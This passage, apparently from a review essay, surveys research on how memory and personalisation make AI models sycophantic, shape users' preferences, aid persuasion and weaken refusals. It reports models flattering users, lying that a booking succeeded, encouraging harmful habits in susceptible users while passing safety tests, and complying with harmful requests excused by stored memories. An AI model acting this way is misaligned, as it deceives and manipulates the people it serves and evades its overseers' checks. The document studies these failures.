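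Writer's other paper, *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), tests how a mistake gets into the notes. The researchers simulated conversations in which a user states a misconception, such as that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA (it pairs with thymine), and the assistant gently corrects it. Three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, extracted notes from the conversation, and a model then answered a related question with the notes in its prompt. The researchers counted how often the model now chose the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

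On science and medicine questions, the effect was small. GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer 1.5% of the time with the whole conversation and 4.3% with Mem0's notes. On moral dilemmas where most people agree on the right conduct, its rate rose from 6.1% to 41.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the same dilemmas rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. Writer advertises this as a 25-fold increase, a multiple that is large partly because the starting rate was low.

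Mem0 mainly kept what the user had said and dropped the assistant's corrections, so its rate on the moral dilemmas was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or challenged them (42.1%). With Zep, which also records the assistant's side, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant challenged the user. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. Notes from a user who had been right were just as influential, and led the model to correct 86.7% of the moral answers it had got wrong.

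Zep, which sells one of the systems tested, argues in its reply, *Sycophancy is a design choice*, that much of the apparent sycophancy came from models following the test's instructions to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories". Bensal and colleagues' results give this limited support. Replacing the memory instructions with minimal ones lowered the average sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas from 31.2% to 27.7%. Keeping the minimal instructions but replacing the notes with the original conversation lowered it further, to 12.6%. The content of the notes therefore mattered more than the instructions, and Zep accepts that the content matters more than the format.

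*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simpler test. Adding a misleading memory before a factual question lowered accuracy and raised sycophancy in all three models tested.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can also become sycophantic in training, before it knows anything about a particular user. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

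OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 and a flattering answer 0, while the thumbs signal does the reverse. Training favours the frank answer if the main signal has more weight, and the flattering one if it has less. OpenAI's changes had each looked beneficial, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

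The update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The episode is therefore mainly evidence about the effects of training one model to please its users in general.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it relied partly on the same thumbs feedback that had helped cause it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It promised to add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems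 as a reason to block a launch.

### What newer models do

The problem persists in some later models. In Jain and colleagues' study, personal context did not affect GPT-5.1, but the model still excused the user in about 41% of its answers. On PRISK's sycophancy measure, where lower scores mean more sycophancy, adding a profile and memories together lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76.2 to 20.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49.0 to 12.4. The two studies' results probably differ because PRISK's profiles include a preference about the matter in question, whereas the students' chats rarely touched on the quarrels in the Reddit stories.

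The most careful recent estimate is smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for a challenge. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, each written to invite agreement. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The grader's verdicts matched human annotators' about 92% of the time.

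A conversation with a different invented user also raised inappropriate agreement, so the personal information does not have to be about the person asking. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, but unrelated chats raised sycophancy in three of the models Jain and colleagues tested. The results may differ because the unrelated chats were dialogues with an assistant.

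Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined whether human feedback teaches models to flatter. In three large datasets of people's choices between answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gaps were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and were often largest where the user was right. Ordinary preference data therefore somewhat favours agreement, but less than the GPT-4o episode might suggest.

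### Fitting an answer or bending it

Personalisation is supposed to change answers, so a test that counts every change as a fault will exaggerate the problem. For example, in an earlier workshop version of Writer's memory paper, the researchers stored a user's favourite, such as a dystopian novel, and then asked for creative suggestions. According to the results reproduced in Zep's reply, GPT-5.2's answer matched the stored favourite 21.1% of the time with no context, 55.7% with the earlier conversation, 57.9% with Zep's memory and 87.3% with Mem0's. Zep objects that recommending a favourite dystopian novel to someone who asks for a dystopian novel is what the product is meant to do. This is only partly convincing, because a person who names a favourite novel has presumably read it, and suggesting a similar book would make better use of the memory.

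One way to tell good adaptation from sycophancy is to change the user's opinions in the stored information, keep their circumstances the same, and compare the answers. Tone, length and examples may differ, but the facts and the verdict should not. Suppose a new note says that Ben, who takes warfarin in the earlier example, thinks doctors exaggerate the danger of mixing drugs. The assistant might explain its warning about ibuprofen at greater length, but it should still give the warning. If the note instead says that he has stopped taking warfarin, the advice may change because his circumstances have changed.

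The same test works when a user asks "Was I wrong?" If the assistant remembers that a friend has cancelled on the user five times, that circumstance could reasonably change its verdict, but remembering that the user hates criticism should change only the wording. Taste is the main exception, since a liking for dystopian novels is an opinion but is also what makes a recommendation right. Political questions are harder, because an answer's choice of facts can slant it even when every statement is true.

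Researchers are starting to measure these parts separately. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) adds randomly generated user descriptions to prompts for nine models. Answers became more emotionally attuned to the user, while the effect on independent judgement depended on the model's role. *OP-Bench* (2026) scores sycophancy about facts separately from sycophancy about values. It also checks whether a model agrees when a user falsely claims to have told it something, a fault that swapping opinions would not reveal.

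### Which countermeasures work

Several studies have tested ways to reduce sycophancy. The table shows one result for each method and the same model's score without personal information. The last three rows are for GPT-5.2 answering the moral dilemmas with Mem0's notes.

| Countermeasure | Measure | Before | After | No personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model first considers whether it needs the personal information | GPT-5.4-mini's sycophancy score (higher is better) | 20.3 | 48.0 | 99.5 |
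| A second model filters out biasing preferences | GPT-5.2's accuracy on company filings | 49% | 67% | 87% |
| A warning that memories may be opinions or mistakes | Switches to the user's wrong answer | 41.0% | 26.5% | 1.0% |
| Notes that include the assistant's replies | Switches to the user's wrong answer | 41.0% | 20.3% | 1.0% |
| A prose summary in place of separate notes | Switches to the user's wrong answer | 41.0% | 12.8% | 1.0% |

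Having the model reflect before answering works best against irrelevant personal details. On PRISK's scale, it improved Claude Haiku 4.5's score for irrelevant personalisation from 15.6 to 91.0. It helped much less when personal information narrowed the range of options a model offered. GPT-5.4-mini went from offering 39.1% of the useful options to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% without personal information. It is easier for a model to remove an irrelevant mention of the user's job than to find an option it never considered.

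The methods also have drawbacks. The filter needs an extra run of a language model and can miss technical preferences that are hard to recognise as misleading. The warning about memories reduced the accuracy of ordinary recall from 73.6% to 72.6%, while the other two changes to the notes raised it to about 75%.

However, those two are not ready to use. To make Mem0 record the assistant's replies, Bensal and colleagues labelled them as the user's words, so the notes often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user. A better version would record who said what. Their summaries cannot take in new information, and repeatedly rewriting them to add it could remove the corrections again, much as rewriting removed the conditions from GPT-5.4's lessons about puzzles.

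Training has been less successful so far. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples containing misleading preferences to teach them to ignore such preferences, but the models remained vulnerable. Labelling each preference with a reliability score helped some model families moderately.

Some of these methods completely undid the harm from personal information where that harm had been small. Reflection raised GPT-5.4-mini's score for irrelevant personalisation from 96.5 to 100, and summaries reduced how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on science and medicine to 1.3%, the same as with no context. But none of the results in the table shows a full recovery. A temporary chat without memory is therefore a sensible choice for a question whose answer should not depend on who is asking. It removes only the part of the problem that personalisation adds, since the models in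 Jain and colleagues' study excused the user in 30% to 73% of their answers even with no context.

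## Can a personalised system change what its user wants and believes?

Preference shaping occurs when a system changes what its user wants or believes, whether or not anyone intended it. The change lasts longer than the effect of a sycophantic answer, which may end with the conversation.

Suppose Nora asks an assistant to choose something for her to read each evening. She likes long essays on unfamiliar subjects, which are hard to choose well, so her satisfaction averages 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant could offer celebrity gossip instead. She would rate it 0.3 at first, but after five evenings she would acquire the taste, and because gossip is plentiful and easy to match, she would then rate it 0.9. Over 20 evenings the totals are:

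Serving her present taste: 20 × 0.6 = 12

Changing her taste: 5 × 0.3 + 15 × 0.9 = 15

A system that maximises her total satisfaction over 20 evenings will therefore steer her towards gossip. A system that maximises her satisfaction for only one evening will pick the essay, because 0.6 is more than 0.3. The two totals are equal at ten evenings, and steering gives the higher total over any longer period.

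This can happen without anyone at the company wanting Nora to read gossip, because training favours whatever raises the total. Her ratings would not show a problem either, because by the end she is more satisfied than ever. But by her original taste, the gossip would score only 0.3 on each of the 20 evenings, for a total of 6. Gârbacea calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own objectives gradually become its user's preferences.

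### Which Nora should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. In each state *s* the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can now change the person as well as the world:

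*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

This is the probability of reaching a new state and a new θ, given the current state, the current θ and the action. Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, so two versions of the same person can score the same event differently.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the idea, so he scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further one at +100. The running total is positive by the third exposure, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. No course of action is best by both Bob's original standards and his new ones, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

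The same numbers could also describe a man who hates exercise until a persistent trainer gets him to enjoy it. Most people would side with the later self in that case, even if they side with the original Bob in this one. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide which self's judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
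|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person the user would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that person, and may still steer |
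| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, with no change allowed to how preferences would have evolved | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, ignoring the future | Allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one set of preferences the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | That of every version of the user | Often permits only inaction |

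Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks most closely match real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human ratings to final reward, because people rate an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

Using the initial self as judge would protect Nora, but it does badly in other cases. If a man endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained on his preferences would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Optimising for initial reward can also change a person in a way it was meant to prevent. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then finds he hates the life.

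Shortening the system's horizon, the period over which it adds up rewards, seems a simpler remedy, but no single horizon prevents both steering and clickbait. A system that looks ahead ten evenings or fewer gains nothing by steering Nora. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a preference can change once and never change back. They prove that a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the best long-run average reward after it is higher than the best available without it. Nora's averages of 0.9 and 0.6 meet this condition. Clickbait, however, wins the next click and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it.

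ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, allows the system to act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system at all. Among the policies that meet this condition, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off. For Bob, the only policy that meets the condition is to leave him alone. That is sensible in his case, but the same rule would make a tutor or therapist of little use, because they could never do anything a former self might have resented.

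These examples are small and invented, and they assume the designer already knows how each version of the person would score everything. They show that an objective can reward harmful influence, but experiments are needed to find out how often training produces it.

### Training a model on its users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with simulated users. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, talk to users played by other language models, which gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained the model on these ratings, collected new ratings from further conversations, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

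Training used four settings. In the first, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it. In the second, a booking tool always failed, but users could not see this, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the third, users were undecided about something risky, such as trying a first cigarette, and the model gave advice that left out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users had strong political opinions, and the model agreed with those opinions, however extreme. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

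In these runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for the conversations about harmful habits. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated those conversations with a mixed population, in which most simulated users rewarded good advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. Short background descriptions presented the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the majority as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

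The model used the same weights for everyone and distinguished between users by the text in its context window. A deployed assistant's memory adds similar text to the context window. Williams and colleagues expect that giving each user a separate adapter would make the problem worse, though they did not test this.

Ordinary safety tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models scored about the same as before on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour but improved some test scores. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about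 the weather.

The experiment dates from 2024 and used models that are now old, although larger Gemma 2 models behaved similarly. The bigger weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice. The experiment shows that a model trained this way will learn to identify and exploit such users if they exist and leave recognisable traces. It does not measure how many real people would give a thumbs up to encouragement to relapse.

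Later work with real users has found cruder problems. The best-known case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI later admitted, in the statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to attract "Love Reactions" from users. Messages that had received them often ended with an affectionate goodbye, so the model started writing goodbyes. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and 2.8% with aggressive training. In some cases, the aggressively trained model repeated the word over and over.

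*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbot characters in a live product, concludes that models of user approval are unsuitable as a direct training target. People tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, while exchanging pleasantries, so the approval model learns to score flattery highly. They also rarely reward clarifying questions, so it learns to score long answers higher. The developers now use these signals only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several user behaviours over several periods, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalise it. As in the example of Nora and the clickbait, a system can easily raise one number measured over one period in ways its developers didn't intend.

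Saying goodbye too often is far less serious than targeting vulnerable people, but it confirms the first step of Williams and colleagues' argument, that models trained on approval learn to get it by whatever means work.

### Does knowing someone make persuasion easier?

Training on feedback could shape users without anyone planning it. Someone could also try to change their minds deliberately, and personal information might help. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Salvi and Gallotti (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which 900 people debated a set topic with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation, according to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*. Participants rated how far they agreed with the opponent's side before and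 after the debate.

Compared with a human opponent, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1), compared with 50% if they were evenly matched. Gizmodo misreported this as GPT-4 being "64.4% more persuasive".

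The study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4 without personal information also did better than humans, but by a smaller margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans. Isolating the value of the personal information requires comparing GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it, because one result can be statistically significant and the other not even when the true difference between them is small. The two figures therefore don't quite support the conclusion many readers drew, that the personal information made the difference.

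*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) made the direct comparison on a far larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the models in three ways. The simplest added the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it to the prompt. The second fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with participants' opinions and nine other facts about them. The third used a reward model, given the same information, to choose the most persuasive reply.

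Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. Using a reward model trained on persuasion to choose replies added 2.32 points for open-source models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

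The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Salvi and Gallotti's confidence interval is wide enough to be consistent with either a small or a large contribution from personal information. Also, even without that information, a model in conversation responds to what the person has just typed, which may help it argue more than knowing their age or job would. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites further large studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong general prompt, and others in which messages matched to people's personality or values outperformed generic ones.

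Some of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. People may find a tailored message more convincing without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on what they gave.

Tailoring can also make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals that were generic, matched to the recipient, or matched to the wrong kind of person. Matched appeals raised more money than generic ones only in the second study, probably because the people who wrote them were more like the recipients than in the first. Appeals matched to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies. An assistant that has misread its user could therefore be less persuasive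 than one that has no information about them.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly tested personalisation, so there was little evidence to average. The experiments by Salvi and Hackenburg gave the models only a few facts about a stranger. An assistant with a year's record of someone's worries and plans has much more information to use, and the user probably trusts it to some degree. The 0.43-point figure may not hold for such an assistant.

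### How persuasive is AI without a profile?

Models hardly need a profile of the user to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a June 2026 preprint from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

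AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when they were being misled, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the other side had made things up (r = 0.05).

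Among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A new request for donations about four and a half months after the first showed no lasting effect from either. In the 2025 study, by contrast, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

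A single conversation with a stranger may therefore do little lasting harm. But users talk to an assistant every day, and nobody in these experiments heard the same argument repeatedly over six months. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that messages from someone the recipient already knows can be unusually effective.

Users may not notice the influence. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), an earlier study found that people often missed personalised advertisements embedded in a chatbot's answers. When the chatbot disclosed the advertisements, people trusted it less and found it more intrusive, which gives a company that earns money from such advertising a reason not to disclose it.

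### What flattering advice does

Persuasion experiments give the model a side to argue, but flattery can change minds even when the model has no side. Triantoro's *AIs have ‘personalities’* describes a Stanford study of 11 models, which approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when the users described manipulation or deception. In the study's experiments, people who received flattering advice about a quarrel became more convinced that they were right and rated the flattering model as more trustworthy. The study itself, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also reports that they became less willing to try to repair the quarrel.

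Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, they can attribute these differences to the flattery. However, they measured what people said they would do and did not check whether they later apologised. The flattery also did not depend on a user profile, so the experiments are evidence about sycophantic chatbots in general. They apply to personalised systems only to the extent that memory makes a model more sycophantic, which it often does.

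Triantoro also reports experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School in which participants followed an AI model's advice about 93% of the time when it was right and nearly 80% of the time when it was wrong. They may have had good reason to trust a usually reliable source, but they were poor at noticing its mistakes. This too is an effect of chatbots in general.

### Loneliness and dependence

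A companion chatbot that relieves loneliness could also become a substitute for other people. Short trials support the claim that companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use.

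The effects of longer use are more mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but its advantage shrank among heavy users.

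The most discussed finding was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have talked more, or both. The trial also did not vary how much information the chatbot had about its user, so it does not show whether a companion that remembers past conversations creates more dependence than one that doesn't. To test this, researchers would have to give everyone the same companion and turn on memory for a random half.

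Users' own accounts suggest, but do not establish, that loneliness can lead people to accept a chatbot's flattery. One commenter quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) wrote of flattery, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." Other users instead stopped conversing with the chatbot and kept it for practical tasks.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

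In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They asked whether a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not their own, or lead them to act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming that a user is the victim of a plot, calling a partner "toxic" after hearing only one side, and writing an entire message to that partner, which the user then apparently sends word for word.

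Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled, which could still be several hundred or more. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, subjects on which people are likely to want an assistant that knows them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

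The study measures potential for harm. Its classifiers were applied only to conversations, without data on what happened to users afterwards, so a person who got a script for a difficult message may have been grateful for it years later. The study also doesn't compare Claude with and without memory. Its most useful result for developers may be that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Williams and colleagues had to invent users who rewarded bad advice, but this result suggests that such users exist and that training directly on their ratings would encourage more bad advice.

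### Reports of delusional spirals

Some people have come to believe extraordinary things during long conversations with chatbots. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, published by the *New York Times* in August 2025, reconstructs one case. Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, and it kept reassuring him. Google's Gemini, which had none of that conversation history, helped him give up the belief.

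The transcript shows that ChatGPT encouraged the belief at each stage, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. It doesn't show how Brooks would have fared without a chatbot, or with one that started afresh each day. Gemini's scepticism fits the idea that accumulated context contributed to the problem, but Gemini was also a different model and received a differently worded question.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With hundreds of millions of users, that is several hundred thousand people. But psychosis and mania existed before chatbots, and people who have them also use ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't show how many people became unwell because of it. Individual cases are a good reason to test long conversations as carefully as short ones, but they are poor evidence of how common the harm is.

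### Friends and teachers also change us

One objection is that other people also change what we want, and we are usually glad they do. A friend gets us to like jazz, or a good teacher gets us to care about a subject we expected to hate. Carroll and colleagues accept this point, noting that education and therapy are valuable largely because they change people, and that humans help one another acceptably well without a theory of which self should count.

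Language models would still influence people with personalisation switched off. In research that Gârbacea cites, prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

The comparison with friends is weaker in other ways. A friend's motives are usually visible, and a friend who gives bad advice has to live with the results. A company can test thousands of variations on millions of people and keep whichever holds their attention longest. It may also profit from the change in taste, for example if gossip is cheaper to supply to Nora than essays.

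A user's later approval is not enough to make influence legitimate, because the influence may have produced the approval. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about health until she eats burgers without guilt. She ends up truly satisfied, but when she gave the instruction she would have been horrified by this outcome.

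Gârbacea argues that autonomy requires being able to form, evaluate and revise one's preferences, as well as having them satisfied. On that view, an assistant may influence its user if the user can find out what it is trying to change, has agreed to the aim, still hears good arguments on the other side, and can easily stop or reverse the process. Gârbacea would let users inspect and reset what the system has inferred about them, and would have it maximise satisfaction only within limits that guarantee some diversity of viewpoint. The provider must also be accountable for the accuracy of what the assistant tells users, because people are bad at detecting false claims in conversation.

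These conditions would allow some changes that lower satisfaction at first. Nora might tell the assistant that she would like to enjoy poetry and will put up with some dull evenings. The ratings could then be the same as those for gossip: 0.3 for five evenings and 0.9 afterwards. But she would know why she was getting poems, and on the third evening she could ask for an essay instead.

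## When does personal information make a system less safe?

Personal information can help an assistant protect its user. In the earlier example, Ben avoided a dangerous mixture of drugs because the system had a note that he takes warfarin. But stored facts can also lead a model to answer requests it should refuse. Researchers have measured both effects, and their results seem to conflict.

### What a model gains from knowing the user's circumstances

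*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive fields: health, money, careers, education, relationships, social life and life in general. Each scenario pairs a question with ten facts about the person asking: age, gender, marital status, profession, finances, education, physical health, mental health, self-harm and current emotion. In one, an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Some scenarios come from Reddit posts and others are machine-generated. Six models answered the questions with and without the ten facts.

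GPT-4o then graded each answer from 1 to 5 on three scales: sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the advice suited the person. It had the full profile even when the tested model did not. Giving the models the profile raised the average score from 2.79 to 4.00, which the paper reports as a 43.2% improvement. The gain ranged from 37.5% to 45.6% across the seven fields.

This doesn't mean that 43.2% fewer people would come to harm. Advice scores higher on the third scale if it fits the person's circumstances, so a model that doesn't know those circumstances is at a disadvantage however careful it is. GPT-4o also graded its own answers, since it was one of the six models tested. Still, the concern behind the benchmark is reasonable. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a sympathetic general reply comforts one user but is dangerous for another who is suicidal.

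Some facts help much more than others. When the researchers gave the model one fact at a time, emotion and mental health were among those that improved the scores most. When the model could have only three facts, always choosing emotion, mental health and self-harm worked moderately well, but the best three varied with the scenario.

### How RAISE chooses its questions

Few people will answer ten personal questions before getting advice, so Wu and colleagues designed a system called RAISE that asks only for the facts likely to matter. It does most of the planning in advance, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many sequences of choices and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. Here each choice is a fact to ask about. If the system already knows a set of facts *U*, the search next tries the fact *a* with the highest value of

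*Q*(*U* ∪ {*a*}) + *c*·π₀(*a*)·√*N* / (1 + *N*ₐ)

*Q* is the average safety score so far with that fact added. The rest of the formula is a bonus for facts that the search has rarely tried. π₀(*a*) is a language model's estimate of how important the fact is, *N*ₐ is how many times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of trials for all the facts still unknown, and *c* sets the size of the bonus.

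Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has run 16 trials. It has tried emotion nine times, with an average score of 3.6 and an estimated importance of 0.5, so its total is 3.6 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 3.8. It has tried physical health once, with a score of 3.4 and an estimated importance of 0.3, so its total is 3.4 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 4.0. The search therefore tries physical health next, even though emotion has the higher average score.

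When a user asks a new question, RAISE finds similar questions it has already planned for and uses their sequences as a guide. After each reply from the user, the model judges whether it has enough information to answer safely and, if so, stops requesting more.

The six models averaged 2.86 with no personal information, 3.56 when they could ask questions without a plan, and 3.77 with the full system, which asked 2.7 questions on average. Most of the gain came from asking questions, and planning their order added a little more. The paper's abstract describes the total gain as "up to 31.6%", but this is the average for the six models. Individual models' gains ranged from about 16% for DeepSeek-7B to 45% for QwQ-32B.

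On these figures, two or three questions provide roughly three quarters of the benefit of a complete profile. But real users may be less cooperative. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that RAISE treats all questions as placing the same burden on the user. Many people would find a question about self-harm much harder to answer than one about their age.

### When a harmless memory excuses a harmful request

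*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that memory can also weaken a model's refusals. In its main example, a user named Audrey, who likes hiking, makes a harmful request. The model refuses when it has no memory. With memory, it retrieves her hiking trips, treats the request as a question about campfires, and gives detailed instructions. The paper calls this intent legitimation, meaning that harmless facts about the user seem to explain a harmful request, so the model treats it as innocent. The memories are true and come from ordinary conversations, and nobody has tampered with them.

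With memory, the share of harmful answers from Audrey's agent rose from 1.4% to 5.8% on AdvBench, an existing collection of harmful requests. To see how general the problem was, the researchers built a larger benchmark, PS-Bench. They gave five memory systems the chat histories of ten invented people, then made 750 harmful requests in eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and hate speech. Each system retrieved three memories per request. A classifier counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request's premise and gave details that could help someone cause harm. The classifier agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of 160 sampled answers.

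| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With the least harmful memory system | With the most harmful memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
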